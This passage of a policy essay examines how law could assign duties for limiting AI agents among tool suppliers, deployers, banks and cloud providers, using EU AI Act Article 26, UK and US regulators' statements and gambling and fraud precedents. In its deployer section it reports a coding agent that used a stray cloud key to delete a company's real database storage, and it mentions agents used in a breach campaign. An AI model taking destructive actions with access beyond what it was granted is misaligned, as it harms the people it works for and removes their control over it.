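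Strict duties on hosted platforms could also drive customers to free frameworks that they run themselves. A retailer is unlikely to set up its own server to avoid entering a cap once, but it might do so to avoid approving sixty orders a day.

### Tools and connectors

The wholesaler can also limit an agent, because most online services divide the work between a client, which sends requests, and a server, which carries them out or rejects them. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that this arrangement addresses several worries about agents and arguably disciplines them more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. The wholesaler's server can reject an excessive order immediately, whereas a human buyer who exceeds his authority may face a lawsuit months later.

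A tool's supplier may be the wholesaler or a separate firm selling a connector, software that translates the agent's request into the wholesaler's format. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, so one badly designed connector can cause errors on many platforms.

Suppose the connector in the candle case has a field called "quantity" with no unit. The connector's supplier could rename it "cartons of 12" at almost no cost. For slightly more, it could program the connector to reply that the order is for 4,800 candles and request confirmation, which might lead the model to correct its mistake. The supplier may therefore be able to take the cheapest precaution of any company in the chain.

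Yet the AI Act generally gives this supplier no duty. An ordinary connector infers nothing, so it is not an AI system, and its supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider. The exception is suppliers to high-risk systems, which need a written agreement with the system's provider unless their tools are available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover the classification of AI systems, not the duties of companies that supply ordinary software to them.

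Tool suppliers would struggle to apply special limits to agents because they often can't recognise them. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied had stable, published identifiers and internet addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. A duty on wholesalers to cap agents' orders would therefore work only if platforms also had to identify their agents. Wholesalers could state units clearly and ask customers to confirm repeated identical orders without knowing whether the customer was an agent, and these measures would also help human buyers.

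### Agents of several companies working together

The wholesaler may also use an agent to respond to the retailer's agent. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, examines interactions between different companies' agents in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other systems, but each provider sees only its own side, and none can test its agent against every other agent it might interact with. The draft guidelines do not cover the combined risks of separately controlled agents that together serve no high-risk purpose.

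Limits can fail in these exchanges even when every agent obeys its own. Suppose the retailer's agent asks three outside buying agents to find candles, each with a limit of €2,500. If each buys €2,400 worth, the retailer owes €7,200. The retailer's platform can prevent this by deducting the full €2,500 from its agent's budget with each request and returning whatever the outside agent doesn't spend. A limit on running time also works across companies, because each platform can count its own agent's messages and end a negotiation that goes on all night.

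Nugteren cites an experiment in which the models Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when working together, compared with under 3% when working separately. The original study concerned adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, so it is better evidence of misuse than of accidents between honest companies' agents. The Flash Crash of May 2010 is a closer precedent for accidents. One sell order set off reactions among automated trading programs that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in stock market value, although no program malfunctioned.

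After a failure, it is also hard to tell which agent caused it. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts took more than 30 hours to label the records and were uncertain about 15–30% of cases. Today's models would probably do better, but companies that each hold part of the record would still have trouble. Nugteren therefore recommends verifiable identifiers for agents and records detailed enough to reconstruct an exchange.

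Hacker and Holweg propose contract rules that would give sellers a reason to check buyers' limits. An agent's orders would bind the retailer even if they broke an internal limit, unless the wholesaler knew or should have known about that limit. The agent could therefore carry a machine-readable certificate of its authority. If the certificate gave a maximum of €2,500, the wholesaler could not hold the retailer to an order for €14,400. They also propose a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list might include transactions above €1 million.

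### Small platforms and unknown purposes

Compliance costs small platforms more per customer because many of the costs are fixed. If testing, records and approval systems cost €300,000 a year, a platform with 50,000 customers has to recover €6 from each, while one with 500 has to recover €600. Exempting small platforms would leave their customers unprotected and attract fraudsters. It would be better to require only a few simple controls. A spending cap, a record of actions and a stop control cost far less than a full high-risk assessment, and small platforms could share open-source versions. AAIF, which has an interest in promoting common standards, argues that they let the same controls work across several models and frameworks. It acknowledges that following a standard does not prove compliance with the law.

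A platform can enforce a spending cap even if it doesn't know why a customer wants something. The law could forbid platforms to give an agent access to money until the customer has set a cap. Task limits are harder to handle this way because a customer may describe the task only as "help with the business". The platform can then offer a narrower set of tools, but it has no basis for deciding which actions fall outside the task.

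## Duties on deployers

The deployer must tell the agent platform what an agent's task is, because the platform can't otherwise block actions outside that task. The deployer is also in the best position to choose the agent's budget, whom the agent may affect and when a person must approve an action.

### The limits only a deployer can choose well

These choices depend on facts about the business that its AI suppliers don't have. "Restock the shops" might include replacing a discontinued candle with a similar one, and only the retailer knows whether it wants that. A budget of €20,000 may be affordable in October but too high in January, when the shops still have unsold Christmas stock and the rent is due. The platform can see that the agent is about to email three members of staff, but it doesn't know that one of them is a sixteen-year-old who works on Saturdays.

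The right approval threshold depends partly on how much time approvals take. Suppose the agent places 600 orders a month, of which 240 exceed €500 and 12 exceed €2,500. If each approval takes three minutes, a €500 threshold takes the manager 12 hours a month and a €2,500 threshold takes 36 minutes. The lower threshold catches more mistakes if the manager reads every order, but a manager with 12 hours of approvals may stop reading them. The platform could calculate these figures from past orders and suggest a threshold, which would help a retailer that has never set one. But past orders wouldn't show how busy the manager is or how badly a €2,000 mistake would hurt the business.

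TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes they cannot own the consequences* describes advance authorisation as moving the human decision earlier. Before the agent acts, the organisation decides which kinds of decision it may make, what it may affect and which actions still need approval. These limits are hard to set well until someone has seen the agent work. Joint guidance from American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommends introducing agents in phases, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. The retailer could approve every order for the first month and then raise the threshold for requiring approval.

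### Article 26 applied to an agent

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. From December 2027 it will apply to a retailer that rents an agent to rank job applicants, but it will not apply to the candle agent. Five of its duties directly concern limiting agents.

The retailer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Suppose the instructions allow the agent to read applications but prohibit it from searching for applicants on social media. The retailer should disconnect the agent's web browser. A staff memo would be a weak way to comply, because the agent can use any tool it can reach. If the provider writes only "use appropriate safeguards", this duty adds very little.

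A deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For an agent, authority has to include access to the stop control. Somebody also has to be available while the agent works, or the platform has to hold its rejections of job applicants until someone is. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that an earlier paper by UK regulators warned against rubber-stamping. A manager who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each, too little to read a CV.

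The third duty is to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. The retailer could monitor an ordinary ranking tool by looking at its scores, but with an agent it also needs to check the steps that led to them, such as which files the agent opened and whether it wrote to anyone. If a serious incident occurs, the retailer must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

If the retailer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Closing the agent's window may not stop the agent, so the retailer may also have to cancel scheduled runs, withdraw the agent's login details and check for unsent rejections. It needs another way to process applications in the meantime, or it will be tempted to leave the agent running.

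Finally, the retailer must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs on a hosted platform, the platform may control most of the logs. The platform has a similar duty to keep them, but the retailer needs access to them to monitor the agent, so it should make sure before signing the contract that it can export them.

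Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must tell applicants when such a system is used to help make decisions about them.

These duties mostly require the deployer to follow the provider's limits. Article 26 doesn't expressly require a deployer to set a budget, a maximum running time or an approval threshold, although these are the limits it is best able to choose. A provider can require them in its instructions. A drafter who wants them in every case should write that requirement into the law.

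### Regulators on autonomy as an excuse

UK regulators have rejected the argument that a company shouldn't answer for a step that an agent chose by itself. On 30 October 2026, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint statement on personal AI agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these agents, instead of treating them as a new kind of legal actor.

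The forum's members have been blunter about responsibility in their own publications. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that use agents to answer customers or process refunds that "you are responsible" if an agent does something illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Richard Nevinson of the data protection regulator said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents*.

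Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he objected to talk of agents that "break loose", as if they had minds of their own. He argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, people don't hold the tool responsible. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems were following instructions.

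It is less clear whom Ferguson meant to hold responsible. Reuters took the remarks to be about developers who instruct agents. Hennis, who runs a training business for companies that use AI, thinks the same reasoning applies to any deployer whose staff give the instructions. Ferguson's record somewhat supports Hennis's reading. In 2024, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the agency was penalising a developer for what others might do with a general tool. But the FTC has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

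Ferguson's test comes from conference remarks, not a rule, and it is hard to apply to the candle order. The retailer told the agent to restock the shops but did not tell it to buy 400 cartons. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent. The retailer's instruction establishes who chose the goal, but it is much weaker evidence of who should have prevented a bad way of reaching it.

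The UK position has a similar limit. It usefully prevents a business from blaming the software, but it doesn't specify what the business should have done beforehand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, has come closer to doing so. In November it said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and it described good and poor practice for firms, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

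### People who run their own agents

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Suppose a nursery and a parent each use the same recruitment agent to rank twelve applicants for a childcare job. From December 2027, the nursery will have to assign trained oversight, keep logs and tell the applicants that it is using the system. The parent's use is very likely personal, so the parent will have none of these duties. If the agent wrongly ranks an applicant last, the applicant loses the same chance of a job in either case.

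The parent's agent is still regulated, because the provider keeps its own duties. The parent also remains subject to ordinary law on contracts, fraud and carelessness. But nobody has a duty to choose sensible limits for this particular use.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. Inspecting households would be intrusive and expensive, few parents could meet a requirement for trained oversight, and most private use of software affects few outsiders. Agents weaken the last reason, because a person looking for a flat can now have an agent write to a thousand landlords overnight. The boundary between private and business use is also hard to apply to someone who sells homemade candles at weekends and uses one agent for both the business and the family's shopping.

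The UK has no equivalent of Article 26, but its consumer regulator put the legal responsibility on suppliers in a statement on 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK (CMA, 2026). Suppliers must explain an agent's risks, let customers easily control what it can access and how independently it acts, and avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after discussions with the regulator. The regulator only gives customers advice, such as checking their settings regularly and starting with the most limited mode.

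This division is sensible because most people will never read Article 26 of the EU AI Act, but nearly everyone will start with the platform's default settings. For personal accounts, the law could require platforms to set a low spending cap and require approval for messages to strangers by default, and let users relax both settings. If someone looking for a flat has an agent message a thousand landlords, these defaults would protect the landlords better than a duty on that person would.

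However, consumer law mainly protects the user, and compensation law also has gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to Hennis, it lets a person claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving fault. These categories do not include money that an agent spends on the wrong presents.

### Should the deployer carry the main duty?

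The simplest argument for making the deployer the main duty holder is that it alone decided to use the agent. It also picked the job, gave the agent access and keeps the savings. If it doesn't have to bear the risks, it will use agents where a person would have been safer. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, and give its suppliers a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research and, because it sells AI services, would benefit if responsibility stayed with its customers. But the paper also proposes bringing suppliers within regulation, which is less favorable to Microsoft.

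A deployer may not know the risks of the agent it deploys. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers keep what they know about risks confidential, and may not realise that they have created a risk. An agent's tolerance for risk can also differ from its user's, and the difference is hard to detect or correct. For example, a cautious shopkeeper's agent could risk overstocking to get bulk discounts, and the shopkeeper might not find out until the delivery arrives.

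Even a company that writes software can fail to restrict its agents. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, had a coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when the agent had trouble with its login details, it found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the real database. The staging environment was a sensible place for the agent to work, but nothing restricted the agent to it. A small shop would have been even less likely to notice the stray key.

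The European think tank interface argues that as agents become more autonomous, responsibility should move to developers and others best placed to prevent harm. It compares agents to self-driving cars, for which UK law shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison works for part of the problem, because the retailer sets the goal and leaves the steps to the agent, much as a passenger picks the destination and leaves the steering to the car.

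Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, a deployer can extend what an agent is able to do, for example by giving it a company credit card or connecting it to the careers mailbox. UK law also requires self-driving cars to pass what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test, and no such test exists for agents that restock shops. Moving most of the duty upstream would make sense for an agent that has passed a demanding test for one narrow job and whose limits the deployer can't change. A deployer that can quickly reconfigure its agent has to remain responsible for the changes it makes.

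Competition is another reason for a legal duty. Suppose two recruitment agencies each reject 2,000 applicants a month with the help of an AI agent. If a person spends three minutes reading each application before rejecting it, the work takes each agency 100 hours a month and costs €2,500 at €25 an hour. An agency that stops reading can charge its clients less and take business from the other. The rejected applicants are not customers and will rarely find out why they failed, so the careful agency gains nothing to offset its loss. A rule that binds both agencies removes this disadvantage, provided that somebody checks whether they comply.

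The case for a compulsory duty on deployers is much weaker for limits that protect only the deployer's own money, because a deployer such as a candle retailer pays for its own mistakes.

### A large bank and a five-person shop

Article 26 of the EU AI Act has no exception for small deployers. If a bank with 30,000 staff and a shop with five rent the same agent to rank job applicants, the article applies to both, even though the bank hires throughout the year and the shop has one vacancy and six applicants.

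| Duty | Large bank | Five-person shop |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Lawyers and engineers turn them into enforced settings | The owner reads them once and keeps the default settings |
| Human oversight | A trained team works in shifts | The owner does it between customers |
| Monitoring | Staff can compare results across thousands of applicants | Six applicants are too few to reveal a pattern, but the owner can read all six applications |
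| Keeping logs | The bank exports them to its own archive | The shop depends on what the platform keeps |
| Suspending use | Several departments may depend on the agent | The owner ranks the applicants by hand that evening |

The bank has more skill and money, and enough bargaining power to ask its suppliers for test results. Regulators also supervise it. The FCA has reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), so a named manager has a personal reason to ask what an agent is allowed to do. The AI Act avoids some duplication by letting financial institutions meet the monitoring duty through the governance rules they already follow.

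The shop has some advantages over the bank, because its owner knows the job, will meet whoever gets it and can stop using the agent without a committee's approval. At the bank, the person who configured the agent may never meet an applicant, and one bad setting can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. The shop's difficulty is mainly technical, since its owner can judge six applicants but can't tell whether the agent's web browser is really disconnected.

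### Scaling duties to size and control

A law can account for these differences by basing duties on how much the deployer controls or on its size. Article 26 already bases some duties on control. Deployers must keep only the logs under their control, and they must use relevant and representative input data only as far as they control the data. A drafter could extend this principle by requiring deployers to set every important limit that their platform lets them set. The shop might then have three settings to fill in, while a bank that runs its own agent software would also have to build and test the controls.

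If a deployer's duties depended only on how much control it has over its agents, it could reduce those duties by choosing a platform with no settings. The law would therefore need to require platforms to offer a minimum set of settings, including a spending cap and a way to stop one agent. It should also count any control that a deployer chose to give away. A bank that hands its agents to a contractor, for example, can still write the contractor's instructions and end the contract.

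Scaling deployers' duties by size is appealing because the same duty can burden a small firm more than a large one. A two-day training course takes up a trivial share of a bank's working time, but if the owner of a five-person shop attends, a fifth of the staff is away. When the DRCF asked firms about agents and data protection law, they said that small organisations and sole traders particularly needed clarity and guidance. Ready-made settings and a one-page checklist would help such firms more than a long list of exemptions.

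The main objection to lighter duties for small companies is that large companies could qualify for them through subsidiaries. If the duties depend on headcount, a group with 4,000 employees could set up a five-person subsidiary to rank 60,000 applicants a year for the rest of the group. The subsidiary may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes.

EU lawmakers have dealt with this tactic before. The EU's standard definition of a small business includes the staff and turnover of linked companies, so the subsidiary would count as part of a group of 4,000. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offered very small providers a simpler quality management system only if they had no partner or linked companies. These rules work when the companies share an owner, but they don't cover a group that hires an independent five-person firm to do the same work.

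A better measure would be what the deployer's agents can do. A five-person investment firm whose agent can move €200 million needs stricter duties than a furniture chain with 500 staff whose agent can spend €1,000 a week. The law could set thresholds for how much money agents can commit and how many people they can affect in a year. The subsidiary and the independent contractor would both exceed a threshold of, say, 10,000 applicants, whoever owned them. Deployers could still split the work to stay below a threshold, so the thresholds should apply to the combined total for all agents working for the same business or group. For example, twenty agents with budgets of €50,000 each can together lose €1 million.

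Every business deployer below the thresholds could still have a few duties that need no expertise: stating the agent's task, entering a budget, naming a person to receive alerts, and stopping the agent when something is clearly wrong. The candle retailer could do all of this in an hour.

Insurance could cover part of what small deployers can't manage. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes a proposal to make deployers of certain high-risk systems buy insurance or pay into a shared compensation fund. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a shop that caps its agent's spending, and could explain how to set the cap. The insurer would have less reason to try to reduce harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a job applicant's unexplained rejection.

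## Duties on payment firms and cloud providers

Lawmakers turn to banks and cloud companies because a deployer that ignores its legal duties still needs money and computers. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model with a free harness has no model developer or agent platform to stop him, but he needs an account to collect what he steals. If he wants to run a thousand agents, he will probably rent the machines too.

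Payment firms and cloud providers are relatively few, so a regulator can supervise them more easily than a million deployers. Visa and Mastercard carry most international card payments, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Banks already have staff and systems for this kind of work because they have to identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze the assets of people under sanctions. Cloud providers have far fewer such duties.

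### What a payment firm sees

A card payment involves at least three firms besides the buyer and seller. In the candle case, the retailer's bank issued the card, the wholesaler's bank collects the money, and the card network passes messages between them. The retailer's bank knows how the retailer usually spends, and the wholesaler's bank knows what the wholesaler sells and how often its customers dispute charges. The network could notice a new seller collecting money from hundreds of agents in one night, a pattern that no single card-issuing bank would see.

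None of them sees the retailer's instructions or its stock. Some business card payments include a list of goods with quantities and prices, but the seller usually sends it after the bank has approved the payment. The bank might therefore learn about the 400 cartons a day late, and it still wouldn't know that the shops needed 34. A bank transfer shows only the two accounts, the amount and a short reference.

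Banks often can't tell that an agent is involved. A card issued for one agent solves this problem, but many customers give an agent their password, so its login looks like theirs. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing Axios, reports that major US banks found agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts in October 2026. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, points out that banks must now work out whether activity comes from a customer or the customer's agent, because the two carry different risks.

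JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require every agent on its systems to identify itself, label all its traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. Honest companies can make their agents comply, but fraudsters have no reason to.

### Blocking payments for online gambling

The United States has already tried using payment firms to reach businesses that its courts couldn't. In the early 2000s, many gambling websites served Americans from places such as Antigua and Gibraltar. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for payment systems, and firms had to follow those rules from June 2010.

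Under these rules, payment firms need policies reasonably designed to identify and block the forbidden payments, but they don't have to investigate each bet. Card networks can rely on category codes. The seller's bank gives a gambling site the code for gambling, and the customer's bank declines online payments that carry it. For bank transfers, the duty falls mainly on the gambling business's bank. When a business opens an account, that bank must check what the business does. A firm that blocks a lawful payment is protected from lawsuits if it reasonably believed the payment was unlawful.

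The law had a large and immediate effect on companies with something to lose. PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, left the US market, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. But its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over many of its customers. In April 2011, federal prosecutors charged the founders of three poker companies. They alleged that the companies had disguised gambling payments as purchases from fake online shops selling jewellery and golf balls, and had later persuaded small banks to process the payments in return for investment. It is hard to say how much blocking payments achieved, because the same law also created the threat of prosecution.

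The rules also blocked some lawful gambling payments. New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013. About a year later, the state's gaming regulator reported that only about 73% of Mastercard deposits and 44% of Visa deposits to these casinos went through. Some of the others would have failed anyway, for reasons such as insufficient funds, but many banks were declining every payment with the gambling code. The card networks responded by creating a separate code for licensed sites.

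This design works only for categories that a bank can see, and no category code marks an order as too large for a shop. Blocking by category could stop payments to sellers that a regulator has already identified, such as a fake wholesaler set up to collect money from agents. A code that only marked a payment as made by an agent would be riskier, because cautious banks might decline every payment that carried it, as they did in New Jersey.

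### Sharing the cost of payment fraud

The UK makes payment firms share the cost of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule does not specify what the firms must block. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has normally had to refund the money within five business days, though it can take longer if it needs more information. It can then recover half from the firm that received the payment.

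The refund is limited to £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable. The bank can refuse to refund customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. It doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or disputes with genuine sellers.

The equal split matters because the receiving firm opened the criminal's account and may be able to spot him before he uses it. Suppose one new account in 1,000 will receive £8,000 from a fraud, and a better identity check costing £3 per account would detect that account. If the victim's bank deducts £100 and refunds £7,900, the receiving firm owes £3,950, or an average of £3.95 for each new account, so it saves money by making the check. If the victim's bank paid the whole refund, the receiving firm would have no financial reason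 to spend the £3.

Victims have clearly benefited. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that firms returned about £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in claims the rule covered. The evidence that the rule reduced fraud is weaker. According to the banking trade association UK Finance, losses of this kind fell by 2% in 2024, though the rule wasn't in force for most of that year, and were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Criminals also changed their methods during this period, so these figures can't show what would have happened without the rule.

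The candle order would not qualify for a refund, because the retailer paid a genuine wholesaler by card and nobody deceived it. The rule is harder to apply when a corner shop's agent sends a transfer to a fake wholesaler, because it was designed for people who were deceived, and in this case only the software was. A legislator adapting the rule for agents should specify whether deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer, and whether giving an agent free access to an account is gross negligence.

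### How banks' terms treat an agent's losses

Large US banks have done the opposite and put the losses on their customers. They began by restricting access. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the biggest banks turn away agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents may see account information but not move money on their own. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and will keep its restrictions until it has worked out who is liable for payments an agent authorises.

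JPMorgan Chase changed the terms of its digital services on 27 October 2026. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that the terms prohibit third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who gives an outside AI agent access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something unintended. The bank's website terms also make whoever uses an agent responsible when the agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority.

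Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* explains that, under terms that took effect on 24 November, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank accepts no duty to check whether a request is within the limits the customer gave the agent, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer quoted by Colliander, wonders what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on. At Citi, the customer bears the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool or it leaks her login details.

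These terms apply only as far as the law allows. The US rule Regulation E limits what consumers lose from unauthorised electronic transfers. For a lost or stolen card, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports it within two business days. But if the customer has given someone access, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation over the question. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, so an American candle retailer would depend mostly on its contract.

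Banks have a reasonable argument against having to refund every bad purchase. They didn't choose the agent, can't see its instructions and may not know that a customer has withdrawn the agent's permission on another company's website. If banks refunded every bad purchase, customers would also have little reason to choose an agent carefully. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for the accidents too, The Korea Daily reports.

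A bank that bears none of the losses an agent causes has little reason to build better controls. If the bank gives an agent its own login and permissions, it can revoke them without cutting off the customer, which it can't do if the agent uses the customer's password. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes how the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Customers approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan supports sharing data through open banking, which lets customers authorise access without giving away their passwords.

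Banks also have commercial reasons to block outside agents. An agent could move $20,000 from an account paying 0.1% interest to one paying 4%, earning the customer another $780 a year at the first bank's expense. Many banks are building agents of their own, and Citi's new terms exclude them. Legislators should therefore be wary of letting banks alone decide which agents are safe.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

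Cloud providers usually know less than banks about who their customers are. Renting a machine often takes only an email address and a payment card, which may be stolen. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

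SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required operators of computing facilities to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, ask about its business purpose and be able to shut down everything the customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A threshold based on training compute would miss most agents. A server with eight advanced chips performs very roughly 10²³ useful operations a year. It could run an open-weight model for hundreds of agents at once, but would take about a thousand years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that California's current law uses as its threshold. The software that runs the candle agent needs even less, because most of the computation happens on the model developer's servers. Requiring stronger identity checks above a certain monthly bill or number of machines would make more sense for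 agents.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

US export controls already give some data centres a reason to know their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires licences to export the most advanced chips to China. A Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by renting the same chips in a third country. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close that route.

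The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

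ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions an earlier rule set for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The exporter must describe how the recipient checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and must list intended remote users in countries such as Belarus, China and Cuba.

A data centre can comply with the November rule without examining a customer's work, because the rule applies according to where the customer and its parent have their headquarters. It would treat a Chinese retailer's stock forecasts and a Chinese laboratory's weapons research alike if both used significant computing, and it does not restrict a fraudster in Lyon. The rule is therefore a good precedent for requiring hosts to establish who owns a customer, but a poor one for requiring them to limit what an agent does. It is too recent for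 anyone to have measured its effects, and companies may try to hide their ownership behind shell companies.

### Why a host seldom knows what an agent is for

A cloud provider sees its customers' machines and traffic, but customers encrypt much of the content. Even if the provider read everything on the candle retailer's machine, it would find an instruction to restock the shops and an order for 400 cartons, with no obvious sign that the two conflict.

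Hosts can recognise some abuse from traffic alone. Hong describes a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. If such agents ran on rented machines, the host might notice them trying thousands of passwords on other companies' systems, which is suspicious whatever the customer's business. An agent that gradually goes beyond its instructions while using ordinary websites would produce no such signal.

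The EU's Digital Services Act bans governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store. A European rule requiring cloud providers to check whether every agent is keeping to its task would probably conflict with that ban.

### Applying the gatekeeper conditions

Kraakman's conditions for making a third party responsible give different results for payment firms and cloud providers. The conditions concern deliberate wrongdoing, so the table applies them to a fraudster who uses agents.

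| Condition | Payment firm | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak | Yes, if he is abroad or uses a false name | Yes, for the same reasons |
| The firm has too little reason to act by itself | Often, if its terms pass the loss to customers | Yes, since the victims are rarely its customers and the fraudster pays his bill |
| The firm can stop the misconduct reliably | Fairly well, while he needs ordinary money | Poorly for a few agents, better for thousands |
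| The firm can detect it at reasonable cost | Sometimes, from patterns across many payments | Rarely, except for obvious attacks or after a complaint |

The case for duties on payment firms is stronger in both of the last two rows. When an honest retailer makes mistakes, the bank can help most by enforcing a limit the retailer has chosen, while the cloud provider can do little until somebody asks it to stop a machine.

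### Lawful customers, privacy and power

A fairly accurate test for fraudulent payments can still block mostly good ones. Suppose agents make a million payments a day and 1,000 are fraudulent. If a bank's software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of the good payments, it stops 900 frauds and 9,990 good payments, or about eleven good payments for every fraud. The bank could ask the customer to confirm a payment instead of declining it, but this helps less when the agent is working while its owner is asleep.

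Better detection usually requires more information. If banks received the full list of goods and the reason for every purchase, they might catch more mistakes, but they would also learn which medicines and books people buy. A coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Sending banks a detailed record of every agent's work would create another store of sensitive data. Cloud identity checks need less information about what customers do, though they would still burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

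The strongest objection to these duties is the power they would give payment firms and cloud providers. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks after it published US diplomatic cables, and within days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing donations to it. WikiLeaks later said it had lost 95% of its revenue. A few companies had nearly closed an organisation without a court order. If many businesses come to depend on agents, a mistaken suspension could stop a company's purchasing, payroll and customer service at once. A firm with a duty to cut off agents should therefore have to give reasons and offer a quick appeal, and it should not use the duty to exclude agents that compete with its own.

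### Ways around the controls

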